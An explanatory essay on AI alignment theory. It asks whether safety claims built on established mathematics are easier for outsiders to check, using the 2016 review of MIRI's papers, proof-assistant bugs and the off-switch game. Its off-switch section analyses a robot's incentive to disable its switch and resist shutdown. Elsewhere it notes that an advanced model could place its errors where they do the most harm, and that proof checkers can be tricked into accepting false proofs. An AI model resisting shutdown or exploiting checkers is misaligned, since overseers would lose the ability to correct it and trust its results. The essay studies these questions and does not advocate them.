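# Established formalisms in AI alignment theory and whether outsiders can find the mistakes

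## The argument for shared mathematics and the ways a formal safety claim can fail

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend and stay under human control. Much of the work is experimental, but some is mathematical. In the mathematical work, researchers write definitions that describe an AI system, or an idealised version of one, and try to prove how it will behave. They can take these definitions from an established field. For example, a researcher who suspects that a capable machine would resist correction by its operators can express that suspicion in the terms of rational choice theory, which economists teach, or of computer scientists' models of learning machines. An economist or computer scientist who has never read any alignment research can then look for mistakes in the argument. A researcher who decides that none of these theories fits can instead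 invent new concepts, which only a few colleagues will understand at first. Alignment researchers disagree about which approach is better.

An *established formalism* is a body of definitions and theorems that a field outside alignment already teaches and uses. Expected utility theory, from economics, is the simplest example. An agent gives each possible outcome o a number U(o), its utility, which measures how much the agent wants it. For each action a, the agent also has a probability P(o | a) for every outcome that might follow. The expected utility of the action is the average of the utilities, weighted by the probabilities:

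EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

A rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short road or a long one. The short road delivers the parcel early (utility 10) nine times in ten and otherwise leaves the robot stuck (utility 0). The long road always delivers it a little late (utility 8). The short road's expected utility is 9, so the robot takes it. If a stuck robot would also block an ambulance, and the designer values that outcome at −20, the short road's expected utility falls to 7 and the robot takes the long road.

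A Markov decision process (MDP) extends this to a sequence of choices. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent looks for a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in every state, that collects the most reward over time. Causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of decisions and the things that affect them, are another example.

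A *bespoke framework* is a set of concepts and notation invented by alignment researchers and used mainly by them. One example is logical induction, a 2016 theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Another is Vingean reflection, the study of how an agent can reason reliably about agents more intelligent than itself. Both belong to *agent foundations*, research on the theory of idealised agents that is meant to support the alignment of advanced AI. Much of this research began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) listed papers on six problem areas. In July 2016, MIRI announced a new title for the main paper, which introduced the name "agent foundations".

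The dispute is about who can understand and check such work. A claim is *legible* when an outside expert can tell what the claim is, what would refute it and whether the argument for it holds. An *outside expert* is someone trained in a relevant field who does not belong to the community that produced the claim.

### The case for shared definitions

The argument for established formalisms has three premises and a conclusion.

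1. Shared definitions widen the pool of competent readers.
2. More competent readers find more errors, and find them sooner.
3. Errors in safety claims are costly, and experiments may not reveal them in time.
4. So shared definitions are worth some loss of fit between the mathematics and the systems it describes.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) plans to find and fund specialists who do not yet work on alignment. In the agenda that its alignment team published in May 2025, UK AISI expects many gaps in current safety proposals to become well-defined subproblems "within existing fields", such as theoretical computer science. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round of its Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. In one of the 60 successful projects, the economists Dirk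 Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying mechanism design, the economics of rules and incentives, to the control of AI systems. So at least some outsiders will work on alignment when someone states the problems in their field's terms and pays for the work. This does not show whether they would also find errors in existing alignment claims, because the applicants were proposing new research rather than offering to review earlier work.

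Having more people who can follow a proof also helps find errors only if they read it, and statisticians may not read a proof that bores them. Software can check for some errors instead. Geoffrey Irving (2025) of UK AISI told users of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, that they could help by formalising purely mathematical safety results. Someone still has to translate the claim into Lean, which is far less work when Lean's library already contains the definitions.

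Doubts about relying on experiments predate UK AISI. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, that was meant to make an oscillator. Instead, it turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this design on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that when the stakes are high, even extensive testing is insufficient without a formal understanding of why the system should work. UK AISI likewise thinks that evidence from current models alone "may be too weak". Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University whom UK AISI lists among its expert advisors, adds that provable guarantees suit cases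 where a solution has to withstand optimisation pressure, meaning a system searching hard for ways around it.

None of this favours established mathematics in particular, since Soares and Fallenstein used the same premise to call for theory that did not yet exist. The conclusion also leaves open how much "loss of fit" is acceptable, and shared mathematics is not worth using if it no longer describes the safety problem.

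### The case for new concepts

The opposing side believes that the hardest safety problems arise because an advanced AI system will be part of the world it acts on, whereas our best theories of rational action treat the agent as separate from its world. On this view, a claim in the standard mathematics will leave those problems out, and any number of competent readers can check it without noticing the omission. Researchers therefore need to find the right concepts before they seek a wide readership.

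*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) makes this case with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same stuff, may meet copies of herself and can alter her own mind. Demski and Garrabrant think existing theory describes Alexei well but not Emmy.

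The simplest example is a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. An agent that knows itself well enough may know in advance that it will take the five. To compare the two options, it still needs the expected utility of taking the ten, which depends on P(o | ten), the probability of outcome o given that it takes the ten. By definition, this is P(o and ten) divided by P(ten). Both numbers are zero, so the conditional probability is undefined. Some versions of expected utility theory never condition on the action and start instead from a function that gives the outcome of each action in each possible state of the world. But this agent has no such function, because its choice is itself one of the facts about the world.

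Replacing probabilities with proofs makes things worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that takes $5 if it finds a proof that doing so leads to more money than taking $10, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5. "The agent takes the $10" would then be false, and since logic counts any if-then statement with a false condition as true, P would be true. By Löb's theorem, proved in 1955, a system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. So P does have a proof, and given enough time to search, the agent always takes the $5. Any logician can check this argument, even though the problem comes from alignment research.

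Large theories have the same problem. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learning agent, considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. But AIXI itself is not computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that if the world contains a second AIXI, the true environment is outside the class that the first one considers, so theorems that assume the true environment is in that class no longer apply.

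Advocates of new concepts cite precedents from the history of computing. Soares and Fallenstein point to Edgar Allan Poe, who argued in 1836 that no mechanism could play chess because no move necessarily follows from the position. Claude Shannon described chess in terms of trees and backtracking in 1950, and it is hard to see how anyone could have justified confidence in a chess program without that description. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, says that he has to "learn or invent enough math to have the right concepts", and compares the task to Alan Turing's work on computation.

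In a long reply under Altair's post, one commenter disputes the comparison, arguing that people remember the mathematics that turned out to describe something and forget the much larger amount that did not, and that computation may be unusually easy to formalise neatly. Another commenter answers that most experiments are discarded too. The precedents show that new concepts are sometimes necessary, but not whether a given new concept is the right one. Turing's definition of computability had a check that few new concepts get, because he outlined a proof that it picks out the same functions as a definition Alonzo Church had reached independently.

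Researchers can also use established mathematics to test claims that it fails. The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to have it predict its own actions by the same rules it uses to predict its observations. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers usually assumed that this would not work, but nobody had proved it. The paper analyses the idea with algorithmic information theory, an existing branch of mathematics, and reports some positive and some negative results, each of them "perhaps a little surprising".

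Few people hold either position in full. Demski and Garrabrant rely on a textbook theorem. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* asks for the tools of theoretical economics and, in the same paragraph, expresses hope for "new or different abstractions". The two sides disagree about how much of the safety problem existing terms can capture, and the answer may differ from one problem to the next.

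### Three places where a formal claim can fail

An engineer claims that a steel beam will hold ten tonnes, which weigh about 98 kilonewtons. The beam is four metres long, supported at each end and loaded at its middle. The bending moment, the turning effect that the beam has to resist, is therefore the load times the span divided by four, or 98 kilonewton-metres. The engineer divides this by the section modulus, a measure of how well the beam's shape resists bending. If the section modulus is 400 cubic centimetres, the stress is 245 megapascals. The steel should withstand 275 megapascals, so the beam holds.

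A safety claim can fail because of an error in its *derivation*, the steps from its assumptions to its conclusion. For example, an engineer who divides by eight instead of four gets half the true stress and may approve a beam that is much too weak.

The engineer's arithmetic can also be right while a *modelling assumption* is false. If the supplier delivered weaker steel than the engineer assumed, a grade that yields at 235 megapascals, the beam will bend permanently under the promised load. In alignment, the false assumption might be that the human never errs.

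A bridge can also fail when the arithmetic and the steel are both fine. The beam would carry ten tonnes for a century, as claimed, but a gale blows the bridge over. This is a failure in the claim's *bearing on real systems*, which is what a theorem, if correct, tells us about AI systems that exist or that someone could build.

Each place where a claim can fail needs a different checker. Anyone who knows mechanics can check a bridge's calculations without seeing the bridge. Someone has to test a sample of the steel, and a person who does that well may be bad at algebra. Assessing the wind takes someone who knows the site and how bridges collapse. For a theorem about AI, a mathematician or a proof checker can examine the derivation, and a psychologist or an economist may know whether people behave as the model assumes. Judging the theorem's relevance takes people who know how developers train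 and use real systems, or philosophers who ask whether the words in the conclusion mean what readers take them to mean.

UK AISI's work on *debate* has all of these parts. Debate is a proposal to train AI systems in a game of argument in which honest, accurate answers are the winning strategy. The institute lists four things that a developer would have to show:

- training has taught the systems to play the game well;
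- the game rewards correct answers when the systems play it well;
- the systems will behave similarly after deployment;
- correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

A theorem can address the claim about rewards, but it will rest on assumptions about the human judges, who may be systematically wrong on some questions. The other three claims concern real systems, so checking a proof can't settle them. The last is the most awkward because learning theory usually guarantees success only at a rate of 1 − ε, where ε is a small error rate. If ε is one in a thousand, a system that answers a million questions gets about a thousand wrong. Standard theory treats these errors as randomly scattered, but UK AISI points out that a sufficiently advanced model could choose where they occur. All of them could then occur where they do the most harm, even though the proof is valid.

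Shared definitions help most with checking the derivation. They also help with checking the assumptions, because specialists know which conditions their own theorems need and which of those tend to fail. They help much less with judging how a result bears on real systems, since someone can be fluent in MDPs without knowing how developers train or deploy AI models. Demski and Garrabrant's complaint also concerns how results bear on real systems. They object to the separate agent that standard proofs assume, and have no objection to the algebra. Their own work gives an outsider little to compare against a real system, because they say that in most cases they are not trying to connect their research problems directly to particular failures of AI systems.

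### Legible, correct, formal

A legible claim can be false. "Every prime number is odd" is legible enough that anyone who thinks of the number two can refute it.

Legibility also differs from formality and from publication in a journal. The engineer's claim about the beam is in plain English, and a stranger with ten tonnes of sandbags could test it. Logical induction is fully formal but bespoke, so a logician can check it only after learning a good deal of new apparatus. Journal publication means that an editor accepted a paper, usually on the advice of referees. A forum post with clear definitions can be easier to check than a journal article without them, though the venue affects who reads it.

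Outsiders can check some parts of a research programme more easily than others. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes attempts to predict a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings instead of from samples of its output. One result is an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network, to within a stated error, with less computation than sampling needs. The researcher thinks that extensions to other kinds of network are well suited to "parcelling out to academics", each of whom knows one class of functions well. Related questions about real-world data still require too much background to hand over, though he expects that more work could fix this. He also admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", its word for the whole approach. ARC hopes to detect when a model gives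 a good answer for the wrong reasons, but this goal has no mathematical statement yet for an outside expert to check.

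## Checking a proof: the 2016 outside review of MIRI's papers

In 2016 a group of academics checked several of MIRI's papers for faults on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a funder that was deciding how large a grant to give MIRI. Open Philanthropy published the reviews of the finished papers without the reviewers' names. The reviews come close to a direct test of the premise that competent outsiders find errors, although the sample is small.

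### Who read what

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy work of the previous 18 months and received five items: three completed papers, one unfinished draft and one result that nobody had yet written up. MIRI favoured work by newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request, because the funder wanted to know whether further hires would do good work.

Twelve people then reviewed the papers. Four were the funder's technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, all AI researchers with an interest in safety. The other eight were external reviewers, seven of them computer science professors and one a graduate student. Each of the four written papers had two of the advisers as readers. Three also had two external readers, but the fourth, on theorem proving, had only one because Open Philanthropy struggled to find anyone else with the right background.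 The unwritten result had no external reader because MIRI wanted to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, heard it in person and wrote reviews.

Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda and how it related to safer AI. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions. Few theoretical papers get this much attention.

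### The random number in Lemma 7

The clearest error turned up in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016), which studies how a program could use the results of smaller computations to predict the results of computations too large to run. The paper treats this as a problem in online learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program makes a prediction, later sees the right answer and receives a penalty, called a loss, for its error. In the paper's version, the wait for the answer can grow without limit.

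Long waits for answers can make luck look like skill. Suppose that one toss of a fair coin settles the answers to ten questions, a second toss settles the next hundred and a third the next thousand, and that no answers arrive until a run is over. The best prediction throughout is 50 per cent. Under squared error, its loss is 0.25 per question, or 277.5 over all 1,110 questions. A forecaster that always predicts heads loses nothing when the answer is heads and 1 when it is tails. If the third toss lands heads, its total loss is at most 110, so it has a much better record even though it has no information about the next toss.

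The paper's algorithm, EvOp, therefore compares forecasters only on questions spaced so far apart that the answer to one arrives before the next one counts. In the coin example, this leaves about one question per toss. A forecaster is Bayes-optimal if its predictions have the lowest expected loss given what anyone could know at the time. The main theorem is that if the pool contains a forecaster that is Bayes-optimal for some sequence of questions, EvOp's loss on those questions converges to that forecaster's loss. The proof relies on a lemma, number 7 in the version the reviewers read, that bad luck cannot make a Bayes-optimal forecaster look worse and worse for ever.

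To prove the lemma, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor used a standard kind of inequality from probability theory. Let S measure how far a rival has pulled ahead of the optimal forecaster through luck. For every fixed number M,

P(S ≥ M) ≤ exp(−bM)

where b is a positive constant. Large lucky leads are therefore exponentially unlikely. The authors then put in place of M an expression containing t_n, the number of comparisons that EvOp has made by time n. That number depends on the earlier predictions and answers, so it is random too. One of the external reviewers, whose remarks Soares (2016) reproduces in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, pointed out that the inequality does not cover this case. The reviewer's counterexample was to let M be S itself.

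The same problem arises with an ordinary die. If you choose a whole number M from 1 to 6 before rolling, the chance of rolling at least M is (7 − M)/6, which is one third for M = 5. Now let M be whatever the die shows. The roll always equals M, so the probability that it is at least M is 1. If the die shows 5, the formula still gives one third, which is wrong because the formula holds only for an M chosen before the roll.

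The reviewer suggested a remedy as well. The number of comparisons has to be 0, 1, 2 or some other whole number t, and each of these is fixed. The authors could apply the inequality to each t separately and add up the results, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. An infinite sum of chances might be useless, but EvOp's scoring rule gives the forecaster under judgement a small bonus c for every comparison. After t comparisons the rival needs a lucky lead of L + ct to reach a score of L, so the terms shrink steadily and the sum is finite:

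Σ exp(−b(L + ct)) = exp(−bL) / (1 − exp(−bc))

If each term is half the one before it, for example, the sum is only twice the first term. The revised preprint uses this argument.

Lemma 7 had other gaps. Its proof requires the rival's expected luck at each comparison to be zero, given everything observed so far. But the definitions also depended on how many comparisons there would ever be. Knowing that another comparison is coming gives some information about the future, and the expected luck may then not be zero. The paper also stated without proof that its sequence of observations was a Markov chain, and the next lemma had the same faults because it relied on this one. The reviewer wrote that the validity of the results "cannot be established", but suspected that someone could repair the proof "with considerable effort".

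Soares, a co-author and MIRI's executive director at the time, agreed that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor wrote clarifications confirming that the definitions used only past observations and that the sequence was a Markov chain. The authors updated the preprint in September 2016, about five months after it first appeared. In a footnote to the new version, they concede that one definition is still "somewhat ill-defined" and give a precise one.

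The proof, just repaired in response to an expert, contains another mistake, a false inequality. EvOp makes separate comparisons for different sizes of disagreement, 1/m for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the bonus c is proportional to 1/m². The factor 1/(1 − exp(−bc)) is smallest at m = 1, but the proof uses its value there as an upper bound for every m. If bc is 1 when m = 1, the factor is about 1.6 there and about 100 when m = 10. The lemma still holds, because the factor grows only about as fast as m² and the proof multiplies it by exp(−bm), which shrinks much faster.

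Soares answers extracts from three reviews of this paper, and only one reviewer's extracts mention the gaps in the proof. The second external reviewer objects that the setting is too general for useful theory. The adviser finds the proof "a bit complicated" compared with the standard approach. This fits the premise that a larger number of competent readers will find more errors, and suggests that one or two may be too few. The error was in applying a standard kind of inequality, and a probability theorist can see that t_n is random without having an opinion about AI.

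### Would the existing framework have been enough?

The same reviewer thought much of the paper's apparatus was unnecessary. Other researchers had already developed a framework for online learning with delayed feedback, which the reviewer thought would have been "completely sufficient" in place of MIRI's unclear notation and definitions. For example, *Online Learning Under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani et al., 2013) gives general methods for adapting algorithms designed for immediate feedback to handle delays. It also shows how delay affects regret, the difference between a learner's total loss and that of the best forecaster in hindsight. Delay adds to regret when the answers are random and multiplies it when an adversary chooses them.

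Soares replied that MIRI's problem differed subtly from standard online learning, and that "we do actually care about the differences". The coin example shows one difference. After the third toss, the 50 per cent forecaster has an average regret of at least 0.15 per question, because always predicting heads would have done that much better. If every run is ten times as long as the last, the same gap appears at the end of each run, compared with always predicting heads or always predicting tails. The best possible forecaster's average regret therefore never converges to zero, so regret is the wrong way to judge it. Delays can also be infinite in the problem MIRI wanted to model, since some programs never finish running.

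The reviewer also asked why the authors had not used "the simplest algorithm of all", the exponentially weighted average. This method gives each forecaster a weight that shrinks exponentially as its losses grow, and predicts the weighted average of their forecasts. Soares pointed out that a section of the paper describes an environment designed to defeat this method. In that environment, after a long run of heads, nearly all the weight goes to the forecaster that always predicts heads. Letting the weights fade over time does not help.

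The reviewer was right about the proof but had overlooked the reason for rejecting the obvious tool. The notation may have contributed to this oversight. Soares admitted that it was "more unusual than it needed to be" because the authors came from outside the subfield. The adviser could not tell whether the complicated proof came from "insufficient acquaintance with the relevant literature" or from a real need for something new. A paper that started from the standard framework and then showed where it failed would have settled this question. It would also have been easier to read, and it would have kept what was new about the problem, which critics of borrowed mathematics fear losing.

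### A paper in an established system

The theorem-proving paper had a different reception. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) used higher-order logic (HOL) and HOL4, a program with which logicians and computer scientists were already constructing and checking proofs. Ramana Kumar, then at the University of Cambridge, was a major contributor to the HOL software. The paper had also passed peer review at a conference on interactive theorem proving.

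The paper is about how a reasoning system can trust its own proofs. To do this, the system would need to infer φ from "there is a proof of φ", for any statement φ. Löb's theorem, which also caused trouble for the agent choosing between $5 and $10, implies that a consistent system cannot prove this step for every φ. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assume the existence of a large cardinal, an infinity so big that the usual axioms of mathematics cannot prove it exists. With this assumption, they build a model of HOL inside HOL, and anything provable in HOL is true in the model. They then show how to make φ mean the same thing inside and outside the model, so if φ is provable, it holds outside too.

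The external reviewer thought the work technically impressive and believed that relatively few computer scientists could have done it. That is partly why reviewers were hard to find. When a paper uses an established formalism, a community of readers already knows the definitions, but very few of them may be able to judge a specialised result.

The reviewer noted that Fallenstein and Kumar motivate their work with programs that update themselves but had not tried out any such case. The reviewer also noticed that they had formalised a proof system inside HOL but had apparently not built a working checker for it there, though the intended applications seemed to need one. The reviewer said this point "might easily be missed by non-experts". Soares agreed with this overview and reported that a follow-up project was going slowly because HOL itself needed development.

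Open Philanthropy's advisers questioned whether the result mattered for AI. One of them expected advanced AI systems to reason by rules of thumb and use logic only where it helped, so the problem the paper solves might never arise. Soares answered that if a rule of thumb approximates a method that doesn't work, the rule probably won't work well either. He added that MIRI didn't plan to build AI out of theorem provers, but wanted to understand reliable self-reference and to push the designers of verification tools towards systems that change over time. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2015), gives a similar reason, that few people had tried modelling verification systems inside themselves. Nobody in this exchange disputed the proof, but its familiar notation didn't help settle whether the result mattered for AI.

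### The verdict and the grant

Open Philanthropy judged the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive overall, with the HOL paper as a notable exception. It compared the total output to what one might expect an intelligent graduate student to produce in one to three years without supervision. The advisers generally did not think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of advanced AI. They agreed most strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

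Some criticism concerned what the definitions left out. "Inductive Coherence", another of the papers, sets conditions on how a reasoner's probabilities for mathematical statements should behave in the long run. One adviser observed that a system could satisfy them and still be certain of something it had not proved, if more computing time would lead it to correct itself. Such a system might be dangerous on any real computer. An external reviewer wanted natural examples in which the algorithm gave sensible probabilities and earlier methods did not, and Soares accepted that the lack of such examples was a weakness.

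Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. It decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. The proofs played little part in the decision. The funder cited its own uncertainty, MIRI's early work in describing the alignment problem, the value of having more researchers and more approaches, and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. It also noted that Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics the longest, was the most optimistic. His experience may have helped him see value that the others missed, but he may equally have spent so long on these topics because he already found them interesting.

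### Could any review have counted against MIRI?

Before the reviews began, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to predict the results. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI expected that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers probably would not be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for. Soares gave numerical forecasts for the external reviewers.

| Paper | Forecast: bad / meh / good | How reviewers received it |
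|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving (Fallenstein and Kumar) | 25% / 65% / 10% | Technically impressive |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% / 60% / 20% | Unimpressive |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 35% / 57% / 8% | Unimpressive, with gaps in the proof |
| "Optimal Predictors" (unfinished draft) | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed |

A lukewarm review is no evidence against a paper if outsiders are equally likely to rate it "good" whether or not it contains real progress, but then MIRI could not have treated a positive review as evidence of progress either. Suppose instead that a paper with real progress has an 8 per cent chance of a "good" from an outsider and a paper without it has a 2 per cent chance. A "good" is then four times as likely if there was progress. Any other verdict has a probability of 92 per cent in the first case and 98 per cent in the second, so it is evidence against progress, but only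 very slight evidence. Several lukewarm reviews would add up if they were independent, but reviews from people who all lack the same background are not.

This reasoning applies only to whether the work was important. On correctness, Soares had made predictions that were easier to refute. He wrote that he would be "quite surprised" if reviewers found serious technical flaws, or if anyone said that the "Asymptotic Convergence" result was incorrect, typos aside. A reviewer then found that its central lemma did not follow. MIRI could fairly answer that the flaw was not serious, because the theorem still held. But MIRI's motives had no bearing on whether the original step was valid, and Soares did not claim that they did.

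Some of his other predictions were accurate. He expected reviewers to complain that the authors had ignored obvious simplifications from online learning, and they did. But he gave the HOL paper only a 10 per cent chance of a "good", and it had the best reception. When MIRI announced the grant, it described the reviews as "generally negative", called their criticisms reasonable, and said that they mostly matched its low-confidence predictions.

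Soares's replies also suggest that misunderstanding alone doesn't explain the cool reception. When the second external reviewer of "Asymptotic Convergence" wrote that its conclusions added very little to existing knowledge, Soares agreed with "pretty much all" of the review. He thought that neither this paper nor "Inductive Coherence" was compelling alone. One gave a way to respect logical relations between mathematical claims, such as by giving two claims known to exclude each other probabilities that sum to at most 1. The other gave a way to learn from observed patterns. After seeing enough digits of π, for instance, a reasoner should think a distant digit is as likely to be a 5 as a 3. MIRI was interested in how the simplest methods for the two tasks did not fit together, which reviewers could easily miss if they read the papers one at a time.

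MIRI had a fairer test in mind, which was whether the papers led to further results. The unwritten fifth result was logical induction, which combined the strengths of both approaches, and MIRI credited the two papers with leading directly to it. MIRI took this as evidence that the reviewers had underrated the papers. Open Philanthropy expected to stop renewing its support within two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research. Its next evaluation of MIRI's research was more favourable, and a sceptic who had bet $1,000 at even odds against that outcome lost. A later success can raise the value of an earlier paper, but only after years, while finding the mistake in Lemma 7 took only one careful reader.

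### What proof assistants can now check

A proof assistant such as Lean would have rejected the faulty step in Lemma 7. Every expression in Lean has a type. M is a fixed real number, whereas t_n is a function that assigns a number to each possible random outcome. If a theorem holds for every real number M, Lean does not allow a function to be substituted for M, so the author has to find another route, such as adding up the bounds for fixed values of t. Lean would also have rejected the reversed inequality in the revised version, because a false inequality has no proof.

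In 2016 this kind of checking took too much work for most papers. Adams (2016) lists how much work three famous cases took. The Feit–Thompson theorem, an algebra result with a proof of about 250 pages, took 130,000 lines of formal proof, or roughly 520 per page. The Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took 500,000 lines. AI systems have since done some of this work. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) mentions the "vast size" of a proof of that theorem by Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

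Shared definitions still save work when an AI writes the proof, because people have to read the definitions. In *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) redefined the plus sign to mean multiplication, and Lean and its official checking tools then accepted a proof that 1 + 0 = 0. Every step is valid, since 1 × 0 is 0. Lean's main library already contains definitions of probability and conditional expectation that many mathematicians have read and used. Anyone formalising the EvOp theorem could rely on those, but would have to write new definitions of the algorithm's scoring rule and its spaced-out comparisons. A reader would then have to check that these new definitions match the paper. In an entirely custom framework, readers would have to check almost every definition this way.

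The checkers also have bugs. Lean verifies each proof with a small core program called the kernel. Lean's developers (2026) encourage others to write independent kernels, because a disagreement between two of them exposes errors that neither would catch alone. In July 2026 Patrick Hulin, with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, found a way for a malicious program to make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. According to Lean's release note of 22 July, the bug did not affect the recommended procedure for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

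The next bug got past that procedure too. Lean's release note of 28 July credits the discovery to Ramana Kumar, which is also the name of Fallenstein's co-author. Kumar used the bug to "refute" the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that both Lean and nanoda, an independent checker, accepted the false refutation. Kumar had exploited a separate bug in nanoda, which did not share Lean's. Lean's developers published a fix an hour after the report, and the *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* attributes the fault to the implementation, not the underlying theory.

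In September, Trail of Bits described a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean also marked as correct. The proof exploited a bug outside the kernel, in a function that splits text, which the researchers found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. People had to construct all these false proofs on purpose, so the bugs are little reason to distrust an honest author's work. They matter more when the proofs come from an AI system under pressure to produce them, since it might stumble on such a trick. The discovery is also evidence that AI reviewers can now help find subtle errors in software, though not that they can judge whether a safety theorem is relevant.

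A proof also covers only what someone has stated and proved. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* (2026) describes an attack on a formally verified program for handling ZIP files. Automated testing found two faults. One was a memory error in the Lean software that the program runs on, which a crafted 156-byte file could trigger. The other was in a part of the program that nobody had verified.

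Verifying a proof therefore doesn't show that a safety claim's assumptions hold or that the claim applies to real systems. If Lean accepted a complete proof of the EvOp theorem, the theorem would still assume that the pool contains a Bayes-optimal forecaster and that the answers to its questions eventually arrive. It would still give no useful limit on how long EvOp takes to learn; Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor write that calling their bounds "weak" is an understatement. Open Philanthropy's advisers would also have the same reasons to doubt that the theorem helps anyone build safer AI.

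## Changing an assumption: what others found in the off-switch game

The central proof in the off-switch game is correct and only a few lines long, so critics have challenged its assumptions. Over about eight years, several groups changed those assumptions and worked out whether a robot would still let a person switch it off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from co-author Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot with almost any goal therefore has a reason to disable its off switch. Soares and three co-authors had already tried to remove this reason by adjusting the robot's utility function, but at best they got a robot that was indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

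Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors changed the robot's goal to maximising the human's utility, and made the robot uncertain about the human's utility function. This makes the game a case of *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), in which a robot serves a human's goal that only the human knows. Uncertainty about rewards makes no difference in an ordinary MDP, because the agent can replace each uncertain reward with its average and behave the same way. The uncertainty matters when the agent can learn about the rewards, as the robot can when a person reaches for the off switch.

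### The robot's gain from waiting

The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- act at once, which is worth U;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off.

A perfectly rational human allows the action when U is at least 0 and otherwise presses the switch. Waiting therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger, and its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. A robot that doesn't wait has to choose before it knows U, so the best it can expect is E[U] or 0, whichever is larger. The gain from waiting is the difference:

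Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average is never less than E[U] or 0. So Δ cannot be negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Waiting yields 10 in the good case and 0 in the bad one, which averages 6. Waiting is therefore better by 4, which is the expected harm the human prevents. If the robot were 99 per cent sure the action was good, acting would yield 9.8 and waiting 9.9, so even a very confident robot does slightly better by waiting.

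If the human makes the wrong choice with probability p, whether the action is good or bad, waiting yields 0.6 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.4 × 10 × p, or 6 − 10p. Waiting is better than acting only if p is below 0.4. For the robot that is 99 per cent sure, the limit is 0.01, and a robot that is certain has no reason to tolerate any error. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer its passenger a big red off switch.

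They also derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π′ is its slope, which measures how strongly the human's choice depends on U. C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because overrides aren't random, and the second is what it would lose if they were. More uncertainty makes the robot more willing to wait, but past a certain point it also makes the robot less useful.

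For the case where the robot is certain of U, the preprint swaps the expressions for positive and negative U. As printed, Δ would never be negative, however badly the human chose, which contradicts the result the formula is meant to prove. The result is correct. If the robot is certain that U is 10, deferring to a human who errs with probability p lowers the robot's expected utility by 10p.

### Good's theorem on free information

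A reader trained in decision theory may recognise the argument. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes a rational agent's prospects worse. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, sets out the theorem and its conditions. Let E stand for each thing the agent might learn and f for each action it might then choose:

Σ P(E) × max EU(f | E) ≥ max EU(f)

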